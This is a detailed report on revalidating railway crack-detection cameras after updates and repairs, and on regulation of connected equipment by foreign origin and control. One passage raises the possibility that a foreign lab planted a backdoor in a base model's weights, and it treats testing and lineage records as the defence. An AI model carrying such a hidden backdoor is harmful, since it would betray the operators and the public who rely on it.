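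The railway could instead specify the result. For example, a camera with the new sensor, detector 3.1 and a threshold of 0.50 must find 95 of 100 cracks on a set of test plates, with no more than a stated number of false alarms. The contract should also fix the image-processing version and settings used in the test. This would answer most of the objection, but a supplier can show compliance only by testing the complete camera.

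## Revalidation after an update or repair

Revalidation means retesting a device to check that it still meets its requirements. Over 20 years, the railway will install dozens of updates and make perhaps 3,000 repairs to its cameras. It can't run every test after each one, so it has to decide which changes call for revalidation and how much testing is enough.

### Genuine updates that broke vehicles

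On October 10, 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to some of its plug-in hybrid Wranglers. Owners soon reported error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*.

The update was for the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks. Jeep's manufacturer, FCA US, described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Incomplete communication between the module and the hybrid control processor could reset the processor, and the car could then lose power without warning. The company did not explain what in the new software had disrupted the communication.

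The recall covers 24,238 vehicles in the US, and Guide Auto's *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025) lists another 1,707 in Canada. By October 14, the US regulator had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US knew of no crashes or injuries. The company made an interim change on its servers to prevent further power losses while it worked on a permanent fix.

The filing lists only the telematics software as faulty, so the processor that reset was probably running the same program as before. Tests of the telematics module alone might well have passed.

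On November 13, 2023, update 2023.42 from the electric vehicle maker Rivian disrupted the infotainment system, and drivers could lose the use of the windshield defroster. Rivian noticed within two hours and cancelled the release, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023). The company released a corrected version two days later, and every affected vehicle had it by November 19.

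Wassim Bensaid, who ran Rivian's software engineering, wrote on Reddit that the company had sent out "the wrong build with the wrong security certificates". The post, quoted in Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*, adds that the proper software had been through beta testing. Rivian's test results therefore applied to a different file from the one it sent out. The railway can guard against this mistake by recording the tested file's hash in the test report and having its update server block any file whose hash is not in an approved report.

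### How many clean tests are enough

The US regulator received about one complaint for every 100 recalled Jeeps, although some owners may have complained twice and others not at all. If 1% of vehicles would have shown the fault on a test drive, a test of 50 vehicles would have had about a 61% chance of missing it (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

More generally, if an update makes a fraction p of devices fail, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

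(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n tests fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three", and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that fewer than 1 camera in 1,000 will fail, the railway needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the railway needs about 4,700 tests in total to show the same thing.

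The tests have to be independent. Restarting 30 cameras 100 times each gives 3,000 tests of a fault that can strike any camera at any restart. But it gives only 30 tests of a fault that affects particular cameras, such as those with a worn memory chip, so the bound on the share of cameras with such a fault is about 10%. Similarly, 3,000 photographs of the same crack provide little evidence about other cracks.

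A requirement that allows some failures also needs a larger test than people tend to expect. The camera has to find 95 of every 100 cracks. In the earlier example, the original camera found 957 of 1,000, but the 95% lower bound on its true detection rate is about 94.5%, so the test doesn't quite show that it meets the requirement. At the same success rate, the railway would need to test the camera on about 2,700 cracks to show this.

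### Comparing two detectors picture by picture

The railway can learn more from the same number of pictures if it runs the old and new detectors on all of them and compares the answers one by one. Suppose it does this with 2,000 pictures:

| | New detector right | New detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector right | 1,902 | 12 |
| Old detector wrong | 3 | 83 |

The old detector is right 95.7% of the time and the new one 95.25%. If each had been tested on a separate set of 2,000 pictures, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

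McNemar's test uses only the 15 pictures on which one detector is right and the other wrong, because the two did equally well on the other 1,985. If the detectors were equally good, each of the 15 would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would then be 1,152/32,768, or about 3.5%, so the new detector is probably worse.

The new detector gets a net 9 more pictures wrong out of 2,000, a loss of 0.45 percentage points, and the 95% upper bound on the true loss is about 0.8 points. If the railway had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to one point in exchange for, say, faster processing, the detector would still pass. A smaller test might produce only four new errors and one correction. Two equally good detectors would split at least that unevenly 38% of the time, but five disagreements are too few to show that the detectors are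 equally good.

McNemar's test can also miss a serious problem. If the detector gets 12 pictures wrong that it used to get right, and 12 right that it used to get wrong, accuracy stays the same and the test finds no difference. But the 12 new errors might all be missed hairline cracks, while the 12 corrections are shadows it used to mistake for cracks. An engineer should look at every new error, and the railway should count missed cracks separately from false alarms.

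The railway can revalidate a new detector with stored pictures. Those pictures contain the old sensor's noise and tone curve, so to revalidate a new sensor, the railway needs side-by-side pictures from an old and a new camera.

### Staged rollout, shadow running and stopping rules

No bench test covers every pole, radio link and season, so the railway should also release updates in stages. It might update 20 cameras and wait a week, then update another 200 and wait two weeks before updating the remaining 1,780. If none of the first 20 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%. If none of the first 220 fails, it falls to about 1.4%, or up to 24 failures among the rest.

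These bounds assume the railway picks the cameras at random. Even then, if 100 of the 2,000 cameras have the substitute sensor, a random group of 20 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them. The first stage should therefore include cameras of every chip generation and sensor type, and a few with poor radio coverage.

The wait between rollout stages should depend on how quickly a fault would appear. Rivian noticed its faulty build in less than two hours, and a first stage of 50 vehicles would have spared more than 1,400 others. However, a three-week rollout in June might not reveal that a detector misses cracks in low winter sun.

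In shadow running, the new detector processes live pictures but nobody acts on its results. The breast-screening team that tried Google's AI this way at 12 sites found, before any patient was affected, that the thresholds needed resetting. A camera may not have enough computing power to run both detectors on 20 pictures a second, but it could run the new one on every tenth picture. If the detectors disagree on 0.75% of pictures, as in the table above, a person would need to review about 75 of every 10,000. This review would not reveal cracks that both detectors miss. Firmware is harder to test this way because a camera normally runs only one version at a time.

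A stopping rule states in advance which results will halt the rollout. Without one, staff who have spent months on an update may explain away the early failures. Suppose 0.5% of cameras stop reporting in an ordinary week. The railway could decide to halt if 2 or more of the first 20 updated cameras stop reporting within a week. A harmless update would trigger this rule less than once in 200 rollouts, while an update that disables 20% of cameras would trigger it 93% of the time.

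The rule also has to allow for repeated checks. If staff compared each day's results separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks. The opposite mistake is to repeat a failed test until it passes. The railway should set the number of checks before testing starts, and keep the failed results.

### Identical parts and substantial modifications in the EU

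Regulators also have to decide which changes matter, since they can't reassess a product after every repair. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) exempts spare parts that replace identical components and are made to the same specifications. It treats a product as new after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the product goes on the market that affects its compliance with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it.

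The European Commission adopted guidance on these terms (C(2026) 5252) on July 27, 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably treat it as their reference point.

The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a connected industrial controller sold in 2026 whose communication module fails in 2028. If the manufacturer supplies an identical module, the Act does not apply to that part. In a variant, the failed part is a communication chip that the manufacturer no longer makes, so it supplies one that does the same job with a different design or firmware.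 The new chip is a product in its own right and has to comply with the Act. The controller is not substantially modified, provided that its purpose and cybersecurity risks stay the same.

The draft reaches the same result for a building controller sold in 2028, after the Act's main obligations begin. Its replacement wireless module uses the same protocols and security mechanisms but a different chipset. The module has to comply, but the repair doesn't make the controller a new product.

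The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the adopted text narrows the exemption to parts supplied specifically to repair a product already on the market or extend its life. According to IBF Solutions' *Cyber Resilience Act*, the decisive factor is whether a change affects characteristics relevant to cybersecurity, such as encryption, authentication or communication protocols. On that reading, a part with a small mechanical or optical change might still count as identical, which would be more generous than the draft.

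The camera's substitute sensor has a different design, so it probably needs its own compliance assessment, although the supplier could argue that nothing relevant to security has changed. Fitting it would not be a substantial modification as long as the camera is still used to detect cracks and is no easier to attack. But the CRA is a cybersecurity law, so a part can comply with it and still make the device perform worse. In the earlier example, this sensor made the cameras miss 127 cracks in 1,000 instead of 43.

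For software, the effect of a change matters more than its size. The draft describes a dashboard that only displays data from machines until an update lets it adjust and restart them. That update is a substantial modification because it turns a monitoring tool into a control system. Adding a small "remember me" feature that stores login tokens on the device is also a substantial modification if the manufacturer never assessed the risk of someone stealing them. But a manufacturer that has already assessed a planned feature can switch it on later without a new assessment.

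A new crack detector would therefore usually be an ordinary update. If the supplier also let the camera stop trains automatically, the change would resemble the dashboard example. Including the new feature in a security update wouldn't change this, because under the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), it doesn't matter how a feature is delivered.

Under the adopted guidance, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, security fixes normally do not count as substantial modifications, "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes". Addleshaw Goddard mentions exceptions for fixes that substantially alter data flows or open new external interfaces in ways the manufacturer had not foreseen. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) recommends reviewing every release for changes to interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies. SCHUTZWERK sells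 security testing, but the review would be useful to the railway even where the law doesn't require it.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that even after a substantial modification, manufacturers need not repeat tests for aspects the change doesn't affect. For products sold before December 11, 2027, which would include the railway's cameras, a substantial modification also creates no duty to bring the whole product into compliance. IBF Solutions adds that whoever makes the change must show which parts of the documentation can stay as they are. The Jeep recall shows how hard that judgment can be, since an engineer could easily have assumed that a telematics update would not affect the hybrid control processor.

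### Planned changes and repairs to medical devices

The CRA does not cover medical devices, as the law firm Steptoe notes. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them, and its rules give more weight to performance. A manufacturer that changes a device on the market generally needs new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers of AI devices could therefore have to apply again every time they retrain a model, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance through predetermined change control plans. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

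A plan has three parts. If the camera were a medical device, the supplier might write them like this:

- *Description of modifications*: the supplier may retrain the detector for new image sensors whose noise is no more than twice the original's.
- *Modification protocol*: it will test each new version on 3,000 cracks that it has never used for training. It will release the version only if the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is at least 95% and false alarms stay below a stated limit.
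- *Impact assessment*: retraining could make the detector worse with the old sensor, so the supplier will test both sensors every time.

If the FDA approves the plan, the supplier can release versions that follow it without another application. If a new version finds only 94% of cracks, or a new sensor is noisier than the plan allows, the plan doesn't cover the change. The manufacturer must therefore choose its pass mark before it sees the results. However, the plan can only cover changes that someone foresees, and in 2027 the supplier may not know what sensors will be on sale in 2036.

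Repairs are classed as either servicing or remanufacturing. Servicing returns a device to the original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications and to its original intended use. Remanufacturing significantly changes those specifications or that use, and anyone who does it takes on a manufacturer's legal duties. Under the FDA's final guidance of May 2024, the classification depends on the effect of the work, regardless of what the repairer calls it.

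Replacing a camera's sensor with an identical one would be servicing. Fitting the substitute without changing the alert threshold would probably be remanufacturing, because the camera then finds fewer cracks. This rule covers the problem that the CRA misses, but only if the specification includes a detection rate. If it lists just the resolution and frame rate, the substitute sensor might meet it. An independent repairer may also not have the manufacturer's full specifications, which makes it hard to tell whether a repair is servicing or remanufacturing.

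### Software identification numbers in vehicles

In much of the world outside the US, a new vehicle design needs type approval. An authority checks examples of the design against regulations, and the manufacturer may then sell vehicles that match it. A later software update could make those vehicles differ from the approved design. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024, deals with this problem.

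The regulation requires the manufacturer to have a certified system for managing updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must determine which vehicles the update is for, whether it affects anything covered by a type approval, and whether it affects other systems needed for safe driving. A failed or interrupted update must leave the vehicle with its previous software or in a safe state. The check on other systems is meant to catch faults like the one Jeep had, although the regulation does not apply in the US and a check on paper might not have found it.

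The regulation also introduced an identifier called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, for example, so the software relevant to steering approval has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register that links each identifier to the software versions it covers and to data for checking their integrity. An inspector can read the identifier from the vehicle and compare it with the approval.

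The manufacturer has to change the R79SWIN when an update requires an extended or new approval. A small bug fix may leave it the same, so two vehicles with the same number can contain different files. The number identifies only the approval the software belongs to, so an inspector who wants the exact version has to consult the register.

If trackside cameras had a similar system, a new detector that changed the approved detection rate would need a new number. Fitting the substitute sensor would not change the number, because the software would stay the same. The supplier might need to extend the approval before selling new cameras with that sensor, but if a repairer fitted it to an old camera, the number would not show the change.

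With all three systems applied to the camera, the results would probably be:

| Approach | Substitute sensor, same detector | New detector, same sensor |
|---|---|---|
| CRA | The sensor itself may need to comply; the camera isn't a new product | An ordinary update, unless it adds new risks or a new purpose |
| FDA | Remanufacturing, if performance falls below specification | No new application, if it follows an approved plan |
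| UN R156 | No change to the software number | A new number, if the approval has to change |

None of these tells the railway how many cracks to test. It could write its own rules for that:

| Change | Minimum test |
|---|---|
| Identical sensor | New calibration file, then a check with the test plate |
| Different sensor | Paired test beside an old camera, with enough cracks to show the required detection rate |
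| New detector | Paired test on stored pictures for every chip, then shadow running |
| New firmware | Repeated restarts, a power cut during installation, alerts to the depot, and a short detection test |

The short detection test for firmware guards against cases like Jeep's, in which a change to one component made another fail. The test set should also grow. The CRA requires manufacturers to test their products regularly during the support period, and Orrick notes that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough. The railway could add every crack that a camera misses in service to its test set, but it should also keep an older set unchanged so that it can compare results over the years.

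### Testing a security fix or installing it at once

A camera with a known flaw remains exposed while the fix is being tested, but installing every fix immediately is also dangerous. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. The update contained new rules for recognizing attacks, which CrowdStrike released to everyone at once because such rules are urgent.

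The railway can compare the two risks in money, at least roughly. Suppose a successful attack on the cameras would cost $5 million and a bad update across the whole fleet $2 million. An untested fix has a 2% chance of being bad, so its expected cost is $40,000. Two days of testing would cut the chance to 0.8% and save $24,000, while a week would cut it to 0.5% and save $30,000. Against this, the railway has to set the cost of staying exposed:

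| Situation | Chance of attack per day | Expected cost of two days' delay | Expected cost of a week's delay | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw is public, no known attacks | 0.1% | $10,000 | $35,000 | Test for two days |
| Attackers are using the flaw | 2% | $200,000 | $660,000 | Install at once |
| Flaw is public, but gateways block most attacks | 0.01% | $1,000 | $3,500 | Test for a week |

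All these figures are invented, and the daily chance of attack is especially hard to estimate. But it can differ by a factor of 100 or more between situations, so even a rough guess may be enough to choose. AI tools that find flaws and write exploits quickly will make more cases resemble the middle row. The last row shows that isolating the cameras gives the railway time to test properly.

Even when attackers are already using a flaw, the railway can install the fix on 20 cameras and wait an hour before installing it on the rest. At a 2% daily chance of attack, the delay adds about $4,000 in expected losses. A similar pause would have spared most of CrowdStrike's customers, because the faulty file crashed computers soon after it arrived. An hour is too short to catch faults that take longer to appear, so the railway should still run the full tests after installation and be ready to return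 to the old version.

Suppliers can make the choice easier by keeping security fixes separate from other changes, which the CRA requires where technically feasible. If a fix changes only the camera's network code, the hashes of the detector and calibration files stay the same, and the railway can run the short detection test instead of photographing 2,700 cracks. The FDA does not usually need to review medical device changes that manufacturers make solely to strengthen security. A hospital that delays such a patch because it assumes the device needs new clearance may be leaving it exposed for no regulatory reason.

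## Country of origin and foreign control as tests of equipment

Testing a security fix shows how a device behaves with that version of its software, but the same supplier will write the next version. Some governments have therefore started to judge connected equipment by where it comes from and who controls its supplier, as well as by how it performs.

### Assembly, authorship and control

A product's "origin" can mean at least three things:

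- *Place of assembly*: the country where a factory put the finished product together.
- *Authorship*: who wrote the firmware or trained the model, and where they work.
- *Control*: who can compel the supplier to act, for example by ordering it to sign an update.

Suppose the railway's government distrusts country X, and three suppliers offer cameras:

| Camera | Assembled in | Firmware and detector written in | Supplier's owner based in |
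|---|---|---|---|
| A | Country X | Home country | Home country |
| B | Home country | Country X | Home country |
| C | Home country | Home country | Country X |

A "Made in X" label would identify only camera A. Someone at its factory could add a component or copy a key, but the home company would still decide which updates to sign. Programmers in country X could hide a flaw in camera B's firmware, and the home company might sign the firmware without noticing the flaw. Camera C looks entirely domestic, but its foreign owner could order the subsidiary to release a harmful update ten years after the sale. A government can also exert control without ownership, by putting pressure on any company that keeps its engineers or its signing server within its borders.

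### The argument from supplier control

The case for restricting foreign equipment usually runs like this:

1. A supplier that can update a device can change what it does after the owner has inspected it.
2. An inspection today can't rule out a harmful update later.
3. A government that can compel the supplier can order such an update.
4. Some governments might do so, especially in a conflict.
5. Owners of important equipment should therefore avoid suppliers that those governments can compel.

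Many devices give their makers this kind of access. Uri Sadot, who runs the solar security company SolarDefend, told pv magazine that manufacturers can already service home and small commercial inverters over the internet, so they don't need a hidden radio to control them. (Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current.) But access also depends on how the product is installed. If the railway's cameras take updates only from its own depot, a harmful update reaches them only after the railway has approved it.

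The supplier's access also differs between firmware and models. Suppose camera B's detector started from a public base model that a laboratory in country X trained. The laboratory may have planted a backdoor in the weights, but it can't change the file once the railway's supplier has downloaded it. The backdoor risk comes from who trained the model, and testing and lineage records address it better than a rule about future control does.

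The second premise is true, because nobody can inspect a file that doesn't exist yet. The railway can inspect each update when it arrives and install it in stages. These steps would expose a crude attack but would probably miss a function that stays dormant until a certain date.

Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, according to a Reuters article that TechCentral republished in May 2025. Other governments can compel companies too, so only the argument's fourth premise singles out particular countries. Mike Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency, told Reuters that China sees value in putting some core infrastructure at risk of disruption. An operator has no good way to check a judgment about another government's intentions and has to rely on its own government.

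The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because an owner could cut off the supplier's access and keep the equipment. Avoiding the supplier also doesn't protect against intruders who break into a trusted company, as they did at SolarWinds.

The argument is strongest for large fleets connected to one company's servers. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption to Europe's electricity supply. Three gigawatts is the combined capacity of 600,000 home inverters at 5 kilowatts each. A manufacturer's server might send a command to all of them in minutes, while nobody could tamper with that many by hand.

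### The undocumented radios

Most of the evidence cited for foreign interference in energy equipment comes from one series of reports about inverters. On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and that the product documents did not list these devices. One of its two unnamed sources said that over the previous nine months experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

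Utilities typically use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, and an extra radio could bypass these firewalls. But the sources didn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found, and Reuters could not establish how many the experts had examined. The report is evidence that some products contained undocumented hardware, but it does not show how common this was or what the hardware was for. A spokesman for the US Department of Energy (DOE) said such functions might not be malicious, but buyers needed to know about them. The Chinese embassy objected to what it called smears.

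On August 20, 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration circulated an advisory about undocumented cellular radios in foreign-made inverters and battery management systems. Reuters' *US Suspects China of Planting Radio Devices in US Highways* (2025) reports that this equipment powers road signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers. The advisory recommended that authorities list their inverters, scan them for unexpected radio signals, disable any undocumented radios, and separate their networks.

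The advisory gave good advice, but it is weak as further evidence. The Department of Transportation said that it summarized "public and unclassified reporting", so it may partly repeat the claims from May. Sadot told pv magazine that nobody had published a well-documented teardown of an inverter with an illicit radio, and that "the burden of proof has not yet been met". His doubts are more persuasive because he had worked for SolarEdge, an Israeli competitor of the Chinese manufacturers.

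The DOE's national laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters. Groom wrote for Reuters in February 2026 that the department's report of January 20 found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had intentionally added malicious wireless functions. Two inverters differed from their official documentation, and the department judged both differences unintentional and non-malicious. It gave the report to some energy companies but did not publish it.

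Equipment can easily differ from its documentation for innocent reasons. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* reports that "as built" documents often list only the communication features the manufacturer has activated. They might therefore omit a radio that came with a standard circuit board but was never switched on.

Thirty inverters are too few to show how common malicious radios or mismatches are. The laboratories found no malicious radios, but even if they chose the inverters at random and would have recognized any such radio, up to about 10% of inverters could still contain one. Two mismatches in 30 is about 7%, but the true share could be between 1% and 22%. The laboratories may also have picked models that had already raised suspicion, in which case neither calculation applies.

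The analysis doesn't refute the May report, because the laboratories may have examined different products, and its published findings concern inverters, not batteries. A search for hidden radios also couldn't show what a manufacturer might do through the official update channel. The DOE thought a single compromised inverter was unlikely to affect the whole grid. Coordinated manipulation of many sites could have larger effects but would be harder to carry out.

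### The bulk-power order

On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the large power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. The declaration is Executive Order 14420 in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* and 14421 in the Federal Register (2026). McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) confirms that the number changed.

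The order covers inverters, transformers, batteries, industrial controllers and many other items, but not equipment for local distribution. It bans a purchase, import or installation only if:

- the equipment is "foreign-produced", meaning that nobody manufactured, produced or assembled it in the US;
- the equipment, or its firmware, maintenance or remote access, comes from someone whom a "Covered Foreign Entity" owns, controls or can direct; and
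- the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage or a cutoff of supply.

The order blocks nothing until the Secretary of Energy determines that the second and third conditions apply. Covered Foreign Entities include governments under US arms embargoes and companies subject to their jurisdiction. Bonner (2026), in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*, counts 24 embargoed countries, the most important being China. The Secretary can add others.

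The second condition is close to the argument from supplier control, but the first may create a gap. If a Chinese-owned company assembles an inverter in Texas with firmware written in China, the inverter doesn't seem to be "foreign-produced" under the order's definition. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026) identifies this definition as one of the most important matters the DOE still has to settle.

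The Department of Energy (DOE) must publish rules by about December 24, 2026. It asked for comments in September and promised "a predictable path forward" for existing equipment and new purchases in *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). It does not appear to have published any rules by early December. Trump signed a similar order in May 2020, but the government never fully implemented it, according to projectfinance.law's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*. The new order may also have less effect than its wording suggests.

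### The FCC's list and model weights

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the US, and it refuses new approvals for anything on its Covered List. The older entries mostly name companies, such as Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. In July 2026, the FCC (2026) added two types of product made outside the US, power inverters and advanced robotic devices. The inverter entry applied "regardless of the nationality of the producer", so it covered a German company's German-made inverter as well as a Chinese one. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that many people still understand the policy to be aimed at China.

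On August 20, the FCC (2026) limited the inverter entry to models that work in parallel with the electricity grid and can accept a wired or wireless communication component. It also stopped counting an inverter as foreign if it meets either of two tests. The first is eligibility for a US manufacturing tax credit, which takes some account of foreign control because it excludes products made with material assistance from certain foreign entities. The second requires the inverter to be made in the US and domestic components to make up more than 65% of the total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

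The cost test can miss the part that matters most for security. Suppose an inverter assembled in Ohio has $1,000 of components, 70% of them domestic by cost. A $20 communications board from country X handles all its remote commands. The inverter passes the test until 2029 and then fails, even though the board hasn't changed.

The robot entry covers machines that move along the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds. They must also have a sensor, a network connection, and software that controls functions such as navigation. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that "software" expressly includes "AI or machine-learning model weights". If the railway bought a four-legged robot to inspect its track, the robot's navigation model would help it meet the definition. The fixed cameras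 and a trolley that runs only on rails would be exempt.

Treating a model as part of a machine is unusual, but here the model's weights only help determine whether something counts as a robot. Whether the robot is foreign depends on where it was built and what its components cost. A robot built in the US from domestic parts would stay off the list even if a laboratory in country X had trained its navigation model.

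Manufacturers can apply for a conditional approval from the Department of War (formerly Defense) or, for inverters, the Department of Homeland Security. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), applicants should be ready to provide details of their ownership, a bill of materials with each component's country of origin, and a dated plan to move production to the US. Moving production would reduce dependence on foreign factories, but the plan would reveal little about the firmware. The router makers Zyxel and EnGenius have received this approval, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

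### The connected-vehicle rule

The US Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles depends more directly on control. It covers the systems that connect a car to outside networks and the software that drives it automatically, if their suppliers are under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Reuters reported that the rule would in effect bar nearly all Chinese cars and trucks from the US market by late 2026.

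The rule exempts software that existed before March 17, 2026, provided no company under such control maintains or alters it afterwards. This follows the first premise in treating old code as less dangerous once the original supplier can't change it. But the software requirements don't cover firmware whose main purpose is to control a particular piece of hardware, so a car's communication module could meet them and still contain some Chinese firmware until the hardware ban begins.

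| US measure | What makes equipment restricted | Equipment already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk-power order | Foreign production, a link to a covered entity, and a finding of risk | The DOE may order isolation or removal |
| FCC listings | Place of production and cost of components | Owners may keep it, but the rules limit changes to the design |
| Connected-vehicle rule | Chinese or Russian control of certain suppliers | The bans apply to new model years |

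### Updates and repairs to installed equipment

According to an FCC fact sheet (FCC, 2026), the listings don't affect devices people have already bought, and shops can keep selling models approved before July 28. But under a rule change that took effect in December 2025, a manufacturer can't modify an approved model once it is on the list. That restriction would have blocked even security patches for inverters and robots that the government had just called a risk.

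The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least January 1, 2029. These include security patches and changes that keep a device working with new operating systems. An update that gave the railway's robot a new ability, such as climbing stairs, might not qualify.

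The FCC may well extend the waiver. In May 2026 it moved the end date of its first waiver for drones from January 2027 to 2029. But an inverter installed in 2026 with a 20-year life will need updates until 2046, and the current waiver covers less than three of those years. After that, the owner would depend on another government decision as well as on the manufacturer's willingness to keep supporting the inverter.

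The waiver also lets the same foreign suppliers keep sending patches, which is the channel that worries the government. Allowing the patches still seems better for most devices, because anyone on the internet can exploit an unpatched flaw, whereas a malicious update requires the supplier's cooperation or the theft of its key.

Hardware changes need a separate waiver. Cooley advises that the change should not improve the device's performance, create a distinct model, or replace a US-made component with a foreign one. If the maker of an approved inverter can no longer buy its communications chip and the only substitute is faster, the maker might have to limit the new chip's speed to qualify. Nemko, a testing and certification company, warns that changing a "logic-bearing" component turns an approved robot into a new model. Wiley reports that the FCC has routinely granted hardware waivers for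 routers, so the process may be easier than it sounds. Replacing a broken board with an identical one presumably needs no waiver, because the approved design stays the same.

The bulk-power order could have a much greater effect on installed equipment. Once the Secretary of Energy makes the required findings, the department may require owners to isolate, disconnect or remove foreign equipment installed before the order. It must first consider reliability, safety and the supply of secure replacements. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) points out that the order doesn't say whether owners would receive compensation.

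The DOE has asked owners what they know about their installed equipment, including its country of manufacture, firmware version and remote connections, and which of these details are commonly missing. It has also asked about measures short of removal, such as replacing the firmware. On equipment with secure boot, replacement works only if the device accepts a key other than the original supplier's.

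### Objections to judging by origin

Much of the power industry would prefer a technical test. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that companies and other interested parties supported the order's aim but thought rules should depend on a product's function and capability, not geography. Bonner's anonymous sources in energy storage agreed and wanted the DOE to build on existing grid security standards.

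A technical rule could limit a supplier's remote access to equipment. This would address an objection that supporters of origin rules can raise, that testing a product misses what its supplier may do later. For example, a regulator could require that no outside company have enough remote access to switch off more than 100 megawatts of equipment at once. The rule would cover a server in California as well as one in Shenzhen, and it would also protect against hackers who break into either. It would be harder to enforce than an origin rule, because inspectors would have to examine thousands of installations instead of checking products at the border.

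Walton (2026) reports in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* that manufacturers also say the origin of software can be hard to determine. The camera's firmware might include open-source code from people in 30 countries. A regulator could ask instead who holds the signing key and who can send commands to the device. Those facts are easier to establish, although they don't reveal who wrote the code. Company structures also make an origin test hard to apply. Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order* reports that it is unclear how the order will treat Chinese manufacturers with operations in countries it doesn't target.

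The cost depends on how widely the government applies the restrictions. An interviewee told Deseret News (2026) that electricity rates in Utah would not rise if the government restricted only the inverters that control wind, solar and batteries. A broader ban on transformers and generators could be much more expensive. It could also make the grid less secure if owners kept using old, unsupported equipment because they couldn't buy replacements.

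One good reason to care about the place of assembly, even if the firmware is trustworthy, is that foreign supplies could stop. Both the order and the FCC's findings mention this risk. A railway with 2,000 trustworthy cameras from country X would still have a problem if a trade dispute cut off its spare parts. It could reduce that risk by storing spares or qualifying a second supplier, without treating the cameras already installed as dangerous.

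### Restricting remote access instead

European measures have so far relied less on where a product is made. The Cyber Resilience Act sets the same technical requirements for products from every country, but lets authorities consider non-technical risks, such as foreign influence over a supplier. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to let the EU identify high-risk suppliers and restrict their components in critical sectors. This would bring the EU closer to the US approach, but the main test would be who controls the supplier.

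Since May 2025, Lithuania has barred companies from countries it considers hostile, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage installations above 100 kilowatts. An owner can still use a Chinese inverter if the manufacturer can't control it remotely. Sadot told pv magazine that since 2019 China has required a Chinese-controlled company to manage foreign inverters, heat pumps and car chargers that can be operated remotely. The DOE's advice to have US-based companies operate and maintain Chinese inverters follows the same idea as both rules.

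This approach suits equipment that is already installed, because the owner can often change who has access without replacing the device. The railway's contract for camera C could require that all updates go through the depot, that the supplier have no remote login, and that a local company do the repairs. The depot should also scan a few cameras for unexpected radio signals during acceptance testing. The scan would miss a radio that is switched off, so an engineer should also open some of the cameras and compare their circuit boards with the hardware bill of materials.
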